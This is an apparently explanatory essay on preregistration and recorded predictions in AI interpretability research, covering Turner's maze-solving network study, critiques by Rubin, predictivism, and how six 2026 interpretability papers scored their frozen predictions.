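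| Outside registry | The registry, which keeps its own copy | The author may have run the experiment first, or may never publish it |
| Registered report | The journal, which approves the plan before the study begins | The author may have run the experiment privately, if the data are easy to generate |

A commit is weak evidence of when a prediction was made, but it can hold the most detail because it can include the exact code that will run the test. A researcher can get both this detail and stronger evidence of timing by depositing a copy of the code with a registry.

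Even the registry's date shows only that the plan existed by a certain day, not that the author was still ignorant of the result. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* mentions an abuse that researchers call PARKing, or preregistering after the results are known. It is hard to do in a drug trial, where patients have to enrol and other people know when they did, but easy in interpretability. GPT-2 small is public and a patching experiment can take minutes, so anyone can run one before registering it. Promising to use fresh prompts doesn't help much, because a new sample from the same templates will give nearly the same average. To rule out an early look, researchers would have to preregister a test on a model that doesn't exist yet or that somebody else is holding back. Otherwise, the record is mostly useful to honest researchers and to readers who want to see what they changed.

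Evidence from other sciences also favours the reviewed form. Choi cites two studies in which registered reports had a lower rate of positive results than ordinary papers. In one of them, Scheel and colleagues reasoned that if the format had no effect on flexible analysis or selective publication, more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary studies would have to be true, and the studies would need more than a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, which is implausible. The evidence for preregistration without review is poor. Van den Akker and colleagues found no sign that it prevents HARKing or p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. Ensinck and Lakens estimated that close to half of the preregistrations on the Open Science Framework, a large public registry, remain unpublished. One paper that credited preregistration and similar practices with highly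 replicable findings was retracted after critics noticed, among other problems, that its main causal claim had not been preregistered.

### Trials in machine learning

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, machine learning researchers tried the reviewed form in a pilot workshop at NeurIPS (2020), one of the field's main conferences. Authors submitted papers without experimental results, reviewers judged the argument and experimental design, and the authors ran the experiment after acceptance. The organisers explained their reasons in *The pre-registration experiment*. The field rewards researchers for beating the best benchmark score, so they tend to leave out negative results, and other groups then waste time repeating the same experiments. The workshop's proceedings include papers on 3D point clouds and on choosing the first examples for people to label.

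A second workshop followed in 2021. In their proposal for it, *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers called the pilot successful. Their own assessment doesn't show whether the format changed what people found or reported. To find out, they would need a comparison like Scheel's, between the share of positive results in these papers and in ordinary ones.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that reviewers' comments before an experiment become more valuable as the cost of computing rises. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer drew up preregistration questions for different kinds of study in natural language processing and argued for registered reports. Jake Hofman, Jessica Hullman and colleagues, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, want to adapt preregistration to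 predictive models, where researchers often reuse test data unintentionally. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) was more doubtful, arguing that copying epidemiology's practice directly would be impractical because model development is exploratory by nature. It suggested releasing new data regularly or rotating the official test sets.

### Predictions about a maze-solving network

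In 2023, Alex Turner's team combined quick exploratory work with recorded predictions. The team studied a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead. Turner favours shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many separate influences on its behaviour, each triggered by particular situations, instead of a single goal. The team hoped to learn whether the network worked this way.

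Each team member recorded predictions during the project. After the first phase of experiments, Turner published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a list of questions for readers to answer with credences (degrees of belief, given as percentages) before the team posted its findings. He also promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or matched his hunches. The post's date shows that readers made their predictions before seeing the results, but not what the team had expected, because the team already knew the results by then.

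Some of the questions had clear answers, such as whether a linear probe halfway through the network would locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Others depended on the team's judgement. One of these was whether "we will conclude" that the network contains at least two sub-policies, one pursuing the cheese and one the corner. One reader asked what "we will conclude" meant, and another left out the percentage and wrote "conclude what you want".

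Readers disagreed most usefully about whether the team could redirect the mouse to chosen places in at least 75% of random mazes by editing a small share of the network's activations by hand. One reader gave a 75% chance that this was impossible, and another gave 7%. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* later reported that changing a single activation could attract the mouse to a nearby target, reliably in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. The post gave examples but no success rate, so it could not settle the forecasts.

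Turner's own record shows how writing down predictions helps and how the practice can fail. Early in the project, he gave 60% to the claim that simple arithmetic on activations could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, raised it to 65% on 9 March, and published all three figures. In 2024, after Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration made such edits famous, he claimed credit for having given 60% to the technique being a big deal for language models. The prediction he had recorded was narrower, and the post had added that working well or reliably was "another question entirely". Readers can see the difference because he wrote the prediction down. But he recorded no prediction before trying to move the mouse with a single activation, which produced one of the project's most striking results, because he was too excited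 to stop and make one.

These predictions guard against hindsight bias, since nobody on the team could later claim to have expected a result they had rated unlikely. But they don't specify how the data will be analyzed. In an appendix, Turner asked readers for the probability that each of ten distances in the maze would affect the mouse's choice, "controlling for the other factors on the list". He didn't specify a type of regression, a number of mazes or a minimum effect, or say how to handle correlated distances.

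### Which distances mattered

In about half of random mazes, the path to the cheese and the path to the top right part at what the team called a decision square. Watching videos, the team guessed that the mouse's choice there depended on how close it was to the cheese and how close each of them was to the top right. The team measured these distances both in a straight line and in steps along the maze, and fitted a logistic regression:

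ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, each x is a distance, and each b is a fitted coefficient. A negative coefficient means a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese, if the other distances stay the same.

The first post named four distances and gave their coefficients:

| Distance | Coefficient | Later verdict |
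|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right, straight line | −2.786 | Real influence |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −1.084 | Real influence |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | Weak evidence |
| Decision square to top right, straight line | +1.326 | Artefact |

With these four, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese. But the held-out mazes had also helped to choose the four. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, dropped variables one at a time, added others, and kept those that affected accuracy on the test mazes. The gain of 14 percentage points is too large to come from that selection. The choice between similar distances is less secure, because the team tested on 2,000 mazes at most, and an accuracy of 83.3% then has a standard error of

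√(0.833 × 0.167 / 2000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

The team had expected the mouse to be less drawn to the cheese when the decision square was far from the top right, because in training it had always found the cheese in that corner. The sign of the fourth coefficient suggested the opposite. The team reported this as a failed expectation, said it was confused, and guessed that the regression was too simple.

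A reader, Dan Braun, warned in a comment that the coefficients of correlated variables are unreliable and that even their signs may mislead. When two distances rise and fall together, a regression can raise one coefficient and lower the other with almost no change in its predictions. Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor, which for a pair of variables with correlation *r* is 1 / (1 − r²). The highest correlation that the team reported was 0.886, which gives

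1 / (1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65.

This matches the factors of 4.64 and 4.66 that the team found for the two distances between the decision square and the cheese. A common rule treats any factor above 4 as a warning.

Grietzer responded with a reanalysis, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), written with Turner's help. He generated 10,000 runs, of which 5,239 had a decision square. Always guessing "cheese" was right in 71.4% of those. He then tested 11 candidate variables one at a time, and six beat this baseline, with accuracies from 73.2% to 77.5%. The fourth distance did not, at 71.2% or 70.8% depending on how he measured it. The six variables that beat the baseline all had negative coefficients when tested alone. When he put them into one regression, only the first three in the table stayed clearly negative. Of the others, one was close to zero and two turned positive.

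The fourth distance turned out to be an artefact, much as the team had suspected, but the result for the third was less expected. Removing either distance between the decision square and the cheese reduced accuracy by only 0.5 or 0.7 points, from 82.4%. In an independent batch of 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance between them did not reduce accuracy at all. The team had included it in the summary of the first post as a "perceptual" distance that mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. Turner's main regret about the first post, given in a footnote to the reanalysis, is having made this influence a headline result.

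Straight-line distance was also the distance best supported by predictions made in advance. Shard theory had led the team to predict its effect, and testing for that effect was the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began. The prediction also distinguished shard theory from a rival, because an agent that simply values cheese less the longer it takes to reach should not be affected by straight-line distance. But the team hadn't decided beforehand how much the distance had to contribute, or in how many batches. If it had required a gain of half a point in every fresh batch, the second batch would have counted as a failure.

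The reanalysis doesn't rule out an effect of straight-line distance. When two variables have a correlation of 0.886, a regression may be just as accurate without one of them, even if that variable has an effect. In regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables, the coefficients of both cheese distances always kept their sign. The other conclusions are also tentative. Adding almost any fourth variable to the remaining three noticeably improved accuracy, and Grietzer calls the procedure non-rigorous. The team found more convincing evidence for an effect of the number of steps by editing mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing any straight-line distance. Edits that isolated the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make and gave mixed results.

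### Rubin's objection

One of the main arguments for preregistration is that it helps others judge how severe a test was. Mark Rubin, who also disputes the harms attributed to HARKing, gives two arguments against this claim in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy of science* (2025).

His first argument is that the claim depends on whose definition of severity one uses. For Mayo, severity depends on how often the whole procedure would pass a false hypothesis, including any steps the researcher kept quiet about. Suppose someone runs three independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate each and reports only the one that passed. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and a record of the three planned tests would reveal this. The philosopher Karl Popper instead defined severity as

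p(e | h, b) / p(e | b),

where *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge. A test is severe if the hypothesis makes the evidence much more probable than background knowledge alone does. Nothing in this ratio refers to the researcher's unreported tests. Rubin concludes that other scientists can judge Popper's kind of severity by public criticism, without a preregistered plan.

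The maze project gives this argument some support, because a reader's comment exposed a problem with correlated variables that the team's recorded predictions couldn't have revealed. But p(e | b), the probability people would have assigned to the result without the hypothesis, is hard to estimate without bias once everyone knows the result. Turner's questions to readers give an estimate free of hindsight. The reader who put 75% on redirection being impossible indicated in advance that success would be surprising. Recorded predictions can therefore also help with Popper's version of severity, particularly when they come from outsiders.

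Rubin's second argument accepts Mayo's definition. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison" and allow researchers to depart from it for good reasons. A researcher might register Student's *t*-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variances, and switch to Welch's version if the variances turn out to differ. Over many repetitions of the study, that researcher would use both tests. Other samples would prompt other changes, so the total number of tests, *k*, is unknown, and nobody can calculate the real false-positive rate, 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k. According to Rubin, this holds even for a study without deviations, if the researcher would have deviated given different data.

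Deviations are common. Rubin cites reviews that found at least one deviation in 59% to 93% of preregistered psychology studies, 84% of articles in a neuroscience sample, and 87% of exercise oncology trials. He reports a reply from the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who thinks peers can judge whether a deviation made a test more or less severe by looking at what the other defensible analyses would have shown. Rubin answers that this ignores the tests researchers would have run if their samples had been different.

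Rubin is right that the exact error rate is unknown, but the plan is still useful to a reader. It lets them see that the researcher replaced the metric, which they wouldn't otherwise know, and ask for the result with the original one. If both metrics give the same answer, the change did no harm in this study.

He does accept that preregistration helps when researchers treat the plan as fixed, which he thinks is realistic only where they are confident that nothing unforeseen will happen, as in industrial quality control. Much of interpretability fits this exception because a researcher can rehearse the entire analysis on exploratory prompts, fix whatever breaks, and then register the code, whereas psychologists can't be sure how their participants will behave. Lakens and a colleague have proposed that registered plans should ideally include code that analyses the data and evaluates the result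 automatically, which is easier when the experiment is already a program. Mahale came close to this in the GPT-2 study, leaving even a software bug unfixed.

Rubin and Donkin (2022) raise a further objection in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*. They agree that a result can't support a hypothesis if the researcher used that result to justify it, but say that readers can check for this in the reasoning itself, regardless of when the researcher thought of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis follows entirely from independent theory and earlier evidence, it doesn't matter that the result inspired someone to work it out. This is a good point about circular reasoning, but it doesn't address selection. After checking that shard theory implies an effect of straight-line distance, a reader still can't tell from the argument how many other implications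 the team tried first or how many regressions it ran.

### The cost to exploration

Another complaint is that preregistration gets in the way of discovery. At a psychology conference in 2018, Rich Shiffrin argued that most scientific progress comes from unexpected results and explanations built after the fact. Trish Van Zandt said that preregistering models would serve no useful purpose. Danielle Navarro suggested that a detailed laboratory notebook would suit people who build models step by step. The three were discussing models of human thinking, but interpretability researchers work in a similar way, trying something, seeing where it fails and changing it.

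Wagenmakers and his co-author reply that preregistration allows exploration and only stops people from presenting it as a test. They think Shiffrin blamed the simpler practice of filing a plan for the burdens of registered reports, which need reviewers. Navarro's notebook would naturally begin with the researcher's first ideas, which they regard as an informal preregistration. They concede that when researchers know very little about a phenomenon, writing a plan may take more time than it saves, and they would reserve formal preregistration for testing the finished model on new data.

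Blinding the data lets an analyst keep some freedom during the test. In a study by Dutilh and colleagues, the modeller received data in which someone had shuffled the key outcome, and so could choose a suitable model but couldn't steer it towards a favoured result. An interpretability team could similarly scramble the labels of the attention heads until the analyst has settled on a metric and a threshold.

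Turner's team recorded predictions while deliberately running the quickest experiments it could think of, which shows that short records don't have to slow exploration down. Writing down a prediction and a percentage takes a minute. The team would have needed a full analysis plan, which takes longer, only for the few claims it meant to present as main findings.

### The predictivist defence

Choi thinks predictivism gives researchers a reason to preregister even while the evidence for the benefits of preregistration remains disputed. Predictivism is the view in the philosophy of science that a successful prediction supports a theory better than an explanation fitted to known facts. Few philosophers now accept the strict version, which holds that fitted facts provide no support at all. Choi argues that the weaker versions also justify preregistration, because successful predictions are a sign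 of something else that matters, and a record helps others see it.

In Patrick Maher's example, someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence of heads and tails. Peter predicts every toss correctly beforehand, and Adel writes down the same sequence after watching. Both then predict heads for the hundredth toss. Most people would trust Peter, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so he almost certainly has a reliable method. Adel's list is no evidence that he has one. Choi argues that preregistrations provide similar evidence about a researcher or laboratory, since they show how often its predictions come true, including the failures that never reach a journal.

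Marc Lange's version concerns omitted results. Choi imagines a paper that reports 20 coin tosses alternating perfectly between heads and tails. This looks like strong evidence of a pattern until a reader learns that the author planned 35 tosses and reported only the 20 that alternated. The equivalent in interpretability would be a paper that reports five prompts on which an intervention worked, when the plan listed twelve.

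This defence doesn't require an exact error rate, so it avoids much of Rubin's second argument. A track record is still informative if some plans changed, provided the researcher logged the changes. But it needs many predictions that are specific enough to fail. Rubin and Donkin warn that people give too much credit to a lucky guess that was recorded in advance. For example, if Turner's 60% prediction about activation editing came true, that would favour him over someone who had said 50% by a factor of only 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. To judge how well his team understood the network, a reader would need all the credences its members recorded, including those for predictions that failed.

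## How frozen predictions have fared in interpretability studies

Some interpretability researchers preregister their studies. Mahale did so for the study of circuits in GPT-2 small, and six other papers from 2026 report how their own recorded predictions or frozen tests turned out. Many of the predictions failed, and several verdicts depend on scoring details that the researchers had not settled beforehand.

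### Scoring a near miss

A function vector is a direction in a model's activations that makes the model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To compute one, a researcher averages the activations on prompts that contain worked examples and subtracts the average on prompts without them. Adding the result to the activations on a new prompt should make the model do the task without examples. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reports having predicted a range of accuracies for each task before running any model:

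| Task | Predicted accuracy | Mean over six models | Distance above the range | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.45–0.60 | 0.813 | 0.213 | Falsified |
| Synonym | 0.20–0.40 | 0.434 | 0.034 | Partially confirmed |
| Category of a thing | 0.25–0.45 | 0.508 | 0.058 | Partially confirmed |
| Capital of a country | 0.40–0.65 | 0.667 | 0.017 | Partially confirmed |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.856 | 0.356 | Falsified |
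| Colour of an object | 0.30–0.55 | 0.573 | 0.023 | Partially confirmed |
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.914 | 0.364 | Falsified |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.958 | 0.458 | Falsified |
| Capitalise a word | 0.00–0.05 | 0.473 | 0.423 | Falsified |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.632 | 0.432 | Falsified |
| Reverse a word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.126 | 0.046 | Partially confirmed |
| Reverse the sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.112 | 0.062 | Partially confirmed |

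All twelve means lie above the top of their predicted ranges, yet the paper counts six predictions as partially confirmed because their means are only "slightly above". The largest miss among these six is 0.062 and the smallest among the falsified predictions is 0.213, so any tolerance between those two values would give the same verdicts. But other tolerances are just as reasonable. With no tolerance, no prediction passes. With a tolerance of 0.05, four pass, and if a mean may exceed the top of its range by 10%, three do. Measuring misses as proportions also changes their order. Reversing the sentiment scored more than twice the top of its range and counts as partially confirmed, while antonyms scored 36% above the top of theirs and count as falsified.

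Nadaf expected steering to fail at reversing words and sentiment, and concludes that both tasks behaved as predicted. However, mean accuracy on each task was above 0.10, the threshold Nadaf uses elsewhere for successful steering.

Averaging over models hides other misses. The mean for capitals is only 0.017 too high, but none of the six models' results is within the predicted range. Four are above it, and the two Mistral results are well below it at 0.240 and 0.265. Across all tasks, only 12 of the 72 individual results fall within their predicted ranges.

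A pass mark fixed in advance would have settled the verdicts. For example, a prediction could have passed if the average accuracy over the six models was within the predicted range, and failed otherwise. None of the 12 predictions passes under that rule. Nadaf could have included a tolerance in the record to give credit for near misses. The record should also have specified how to choose the layer and the steering strength. The paper reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, and taking a maximum pushes scores up, which may partly explain why every mean missed in the same direction.

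The paper's main claim has a similar problem. Nadaf had expected to find tasks where the logit lens could read the right answer from the activations but steering failed. Among the 72 combinations of task and model, the paper reports only three such cases, and ten where steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. The methods section defines steering as working if its mean accuracy over eight prompt templates exceeds 0.10. The reported counts seem to use the best template instead, because they include the category task in the base Llama model as a success, although its mean was 0.085. Applying the stated rule to the published accuracies gives eight cases of the expected kind and nine of the opposite kind. Three of the eight concern sentiment, for which the paper measures readability differently, and excluding them leaves five. Counting by the best template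 is defensible, but it greatly affects the main result.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, scored near misses more strictly. One result missed its threshold by 0.008, about half the smallest miss in the function-vector table, and they recorded it as a failure. They studied small language models that learn a grammatical rule and then lose it while training continues on the same kind of text. After "Sue cried because", for example, a model should prefer "she" to "he". A model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on web text, got 94% of such test items right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500. Models trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories with many examples of the rule, kept it.

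The researchers put their predictions in a registration document under version control before reading the data that each one concerned. They added later predictions as dated amendments, and they also committed the scoring code in advance. For some groups of predictions they named a falsifier, a result that would refute the claim behind the group. The full scoreboard has 42 predictions:

| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
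|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the amount of data | 0 | 1 | 0 | None named |
| Which rules survive in which corpus | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Public models from other developers | 2 | 2 | 0 | None named |
| Theory of the critical frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Mechanism inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Restoring a lost rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Removing a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
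| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Removing a second rule, "a" or "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 | None named |
| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 triggered |

Even this scheme left some terms undefined. One prediction was that removing the "a" or "an" rule would leave unrelated abilities unchanged "within noise", but the researchers didn't define this as within 0.05 until scoring. The delay probably made no difference, since the unrelated abilities all stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. The researchers also had to decide late what counted as a failed validity check, and they logged both decisions before computing the verdicts.

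### Naming the result that would refute a claim

One of the two triggered falsifiers concerned restoring the pronoun rule. Li and Sreedhar had removed the rule from the TinyStories models in all three training runs by replacing every "she" that followed a girl's name with "he" in the training text. They then tried the reverse, adding rule-supporting sentences to the web text. They predicted that the rule would return once these sentences were as frequent as in TinyStories, and they agreed in advance that fewer than two recoveries in three runs would refute the prediction. The rule did not return in any run, even at three times that frequency.

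This failure became one of the paper's main results, that rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore. Presenting it as a result is legitimate because readers can see that the researchers had expected the opposite. To test whether the support had arrived too late, the researchers then registered an amendment and gave the full dose before the point where the rule normally collapses. Again, no run recovered. In one run, the model answered every test item correctly during the dose but lost the rule once it ended.

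A single run triggered the other falsifier. The prediction was that the rule would end up losing to the preference for "he" in all nine web runs, but one run finished at 77% accuracy. The internal measure, the difference in log-probability between "she" and "he", still had the right sign in all 18 basic runs. The results therefore refuted the claim about every web run but did not refute the idea that this measure tracks the behaviour.

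The scoreboard also shows that the abstract overstates one finding. According to the abstract, how often a rule wins in the training text predicts whether it survives, but the two predictions that tested this most directly both failed. The first was that rules with more support relative to the competing pattern would do better within each set of web runs. The rank correlation was +0.8 in one set and −0.5 in the two others, though each rested on only three or four rules. The second was that the two rules that collapsed would have the least relative support, which they did not. The researchers' counter turned out to miss all girls' names in the web text. A simpler counter, applied afterwards, fits the outcomes better, and the researchers have left testing it for later.

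To choose a falsifier well, researchers also have to define what will count as a reversal. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested whether the geometry of a model's activations is more curved in meaningful directions. Holonomy measures this curvature. A pair of arrows that slides around a loop without being turned comes back pointing the same way on a flat sheet, but rotated on a curved surface. Richards measured the rotation around small loops in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, and divided it by the area of the loop. Some loops lay in planes spanned by two sparse-autoencoder features that were both active on the text. For comparison, others lay in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature.

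The preregistered prediction was that the planes with two active features would have at least 25% more holonomy, or ln 1.25 = 0.223 on a logarithmic scale. Each prediction would receive one of four verdicts:

- corroborated, if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 0.223
- falsified, if the whole interval lay below it
- inconclusive, if the interval included it
- undefined, if the data did not allow the comparison

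The result was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Since e^(−0.294) ≈ 0.745, the planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy than the others. This clearly falsifies the prediction, and because the interval excludes zero, it is also good evidence for a difference in the opposite direction.

The paper also says the difference was "materially" in the opposite direction, but the frozen rule doesn't support that. A material reduction would presumably have to pass −0.223, the mirror image of the threshold. The interval includes that value, so by the same standard the result is inconclusive about the size of the reversal. A second prediction, that holonomy rises with the size of the activation within the plane, was also falsified, with an interval from −0.227 to 0.039. Here the verdict means only that an increase of 25% or more is implausible, and the word "falsified"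 alone doesn't distinguish this result from the first.

Freezing the analysis could not establish what the method was measuring. The method assumes that the arrows mostly rotate as they go around the loop, but they can also stretch and shear. In a check after the freeze, Richards found that differences in this distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the result. The planes also differed in how strongly the model used their features. Richards acknowledges that the reversal may therefore have little to do with meaning.

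### Predictions that nobody could score

A prediction can also go untested because the experiment did not meet the conditions for testing it. Richards predicted that, of three kinds of plane, those spanned by random directions would have the lowest holonomy. A fair comparison required planes that matched in the size of the activation within them, but almost all the random planes had much smaller values than the others. The preregistered rule for this case was to declare the prediction undefined and compare only the other two kinds of plane, whose values overlapped.

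When Li and Sreedhar replaced 64.5% of the relevant pronouns, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as they had predicted. But the models in two of those runs had also lost unrelated abilities, and the researchers had agreed in advance to treat the verdict as unscoreable if that happened. Without this check, they could have claimed another successful prediction. The check also prevented them from blaming a failed prediction on a damaged model after seeing the result.

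Such conditions can stop a project before its main experiment. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) asked whether a model represents an operation such as "the next one" in a form that carries over from numbers to letters. In one example, the researcher asks the model for the number before 3 and the number after 3, and takes the difference between the two sets of activations. The researcher then asks for the letter after *i* and adds that difference to the activations. If the operation carries over, the answer should move from *j* towards *h*.

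This question makes sense only if the model can answer such prompts without any intervention. In an earlier stage of the project, Qwen2.5-7B failed a strict screen for this, so Shan stopped before the planned causal experiment. The later design screened each of 36 candidates separately. Each candidate combined one of two prompt wordings, one of three pairs of symbol sets, and one of six changes of operation. A candidate was eligible only if the model answered at least 14 of 16 items correctly for each combination of symbol set and operation that the candidate used. Candidates that failed stayed in the count with a p-value of 1, so their failure could not make the statistical correction more lenient.

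Shan fixed the candidates, controls and pass rule in advance, then ran the test separately on a construction set and a confirmation set. Five of the 12 eligible candidates passed in the construction set, and three of the six eligible candidates passed in the confirmation set. The only candidate that passed in both was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters with one of the two wordings. Its p-value in the confirmation set, adjusted for all 36 candidates, was 0.007.

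If Shan had stopped after the construction set, the paper would have reported five successes instead of one. The four that later dropped out were not necessarily false positives, since a candidate could also drop out because the model answered too few of the unmodified prompts correctly. The plan fixed where to look and the standard a finding had to meet, but it didn't predict that every candidate would pass, so one success in 36 doesn't mean that 35 predictions failed.

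A second run with different software reproduced all 12 estimated effects for the surviving candidate. It used the same model, layers and prompts, so it shows that the software wasn't responsible for the result, but it didn't test whether another model would behave the same way.

### Replacing a test that fails

A preregistered test may also turn out not to work. Dropping it lets the researcher keep trying tests until one gives a welcome answer, but keeping it gives a meaningless result. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) dealt with this by checking each test on cases with a known answer and labelling every analysis by its status.

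In the paper, Shalev Merin asks whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write down. To answer 2 + 3 + 4, for example, a model might first compute 5. A researcher could train a probe to find the 5 in the activations, but it might succeed by reading the 2 and the 3 instead. Shalev Merin therefore compared pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, such as *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If the activations contain the computed value, they should match the sum better than the difference in the first problem, and the difference better than the sum in the second.

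The original version of this test compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference. It failed its positive control, a case where the model was about to write the value and so must have computed it. In an exploratory follow-up, probes could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy for the sum and the difference was also at its maximum, so it could not distinguish them.

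The replacement compares how much of the variation in the activations each value explains. Shalev Merin set its pass mark using 420 simulated cases in which the activations mixed the two numbers without computing anything in particular. The highest score in these cases was 0.19, which the paper multiplied by 1.5 to get 0.285 and rounded up to 0.30. After setting the pass mark, Shalev Merin ran the new test on two positive controls that had not been used to design it. Both passed, with scores of 0.65 and 0.48, and the test gave no false positives in 420 new simulations.

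One of those controls was a substitute. The plan had named a smaller model, but that model solved only 78% of the problems, below the 80% minimum, so its result could not be scored. Shalev Merin replaced it with Mistral-7B after another candidate failed a pilot. Replacing a control after seeing its result would normally be suspicious, but the test had already been frozen and the paper describes the order of events, so readers can judge the substitution for themselves.

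The labels apply to individual analyses, because the same question can be exploratory in one model and confirmatory in another. For example, in an exploratory study of Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, Shalev Merin found that the activations kept a trace of a digit copied from the question. The same measurement in three other models was preregistered, and an appendix gives the status of every analysis. Calling the whole study preregistered would hide these differences and extend the label to any analyses added later.

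The criteria allow for an inconclusive result. A model counted as using a value if intervening on that value changed the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random intervention did. It counted as not using the value if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 2 points. In Ouro-1.4B, the intervention changed 4% of answers and the random one changed 0.3%. The difference of 3.7 points falls between the two thresholds, so the question remains open. With only the 10-point threshold, the paper would have reported that the model didn't use the value.

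### What a pass rate can tell a reader

The highest pass rate, 23 of 29 preregistered checks, comes from *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026). The study covers long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly, as when Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the layers that write the sign, and tried to change the sign by subtracting a single direction from the activations. They collected solutions from five models on two kinds of problem. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, then froze these choices before scoring another 2,253 cases.

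The 79% pass rate reveals little about the main result. In all five models, most wrong signs emerged in the last quarter of the layers. Intervening there flipped 13 of 14 errors in one held-out group in Llama-3.3-70B, though with only 14 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 99%. In Phi-4, the sign emerged just as late, but the same intervention flipped almost nothing. Across the ten combinations of model and task, the share of errors it flipped ranged from 4% to 93%. The paper concludes that finding where a model makes a decision doesn't guarantee that anyone can change it there. Phi-4 is the best evidence for this.

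Readers also have to check which results came from the held-out cases. Agarwal and colleagues scored the causal tests on those cases, but most of their figures combine both batches. The percentages for how late the sign emerges and the averages used to classify layers are combined this way, so they partly describe the data used to choose the layers.

Pass rates from different studies are even harder to compare, because researchers decide how finely to divide their claims. Li and Sreedhar count the effect of a full removal on behaviour and its effect on the internal measure as two passes. They also count two passes for predicting that a tiny dose and a late dose would not restore the rule. Since no dose restored it, these were easy to get right. The table below therefore gives the outcomes in each study's own terms:

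| Study | What the researchers fixed in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Accuracy ranges for 12 tasks | None within range; 6 called partially confirmed, 6 falsified |
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 predictions with thresholds | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscoreable |
| Richards | 3 predictions and a rule for verdicts | 2 falsified, 1 undefined |
| Shan | 36 candidates and a pass rule | 1 passed both sets |
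| Shalev Merin | Most of the studies, with separate marks for yes and no | A verdict for each test, several of them unclear or unscorable |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 29 checks with pass marks | 23 passed, 6 failed |

### Who wrote the papers and who can check them

None of these six papers has an author at a large AI company. Nadaf, Richards, Shalev Merin and Shan describe themselves as independent researchers. Li and Sreedhar are at Harvard, and Agarwal and colleagues are at Missouri University of Science and Technology and NED University in Karachi. Only Li and Sreedhar name a venue, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, and workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference. The findings are therefore best treated as provisional, and so is the scoring, since a reviewer might well have questioned the label "partially confirmed".

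The papers also differ in how much an outsider can check. Li and Sreedhar, like Richards, say they have released the registration with its version history, so a reader can compare the plan with the paper. Richards, for instance, revised the design once before collecting the data, after noticing that the sample size calculation had used activations from the wrong place in the network. Agarwal and colleagues say they froze their pass marks in Git. Nadaf writes that the predictions "were committed before any model runs", which readers can't check without seeing the record.

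Even a public history can't rule out an early look at the results, because one of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes only about half an hour on a single graphics processor. The failed predictions are better evidence against an early look, since someone who had already seen the results would have little reason to register twelve accuracy ranges that were all too low, or to predict an effect in the wrong direction. This reasoning doesn't apply to the predictions that passed, where an early look would matter most.

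Li and Sreedhar also trained 18 more models with new random seeds and registered two predictions about them. They say they haven't looked at the results. Their code and settings are public, and the 18 runs took about eight hours of processor time in total, so another group could train its own copies and score the predictions independently.

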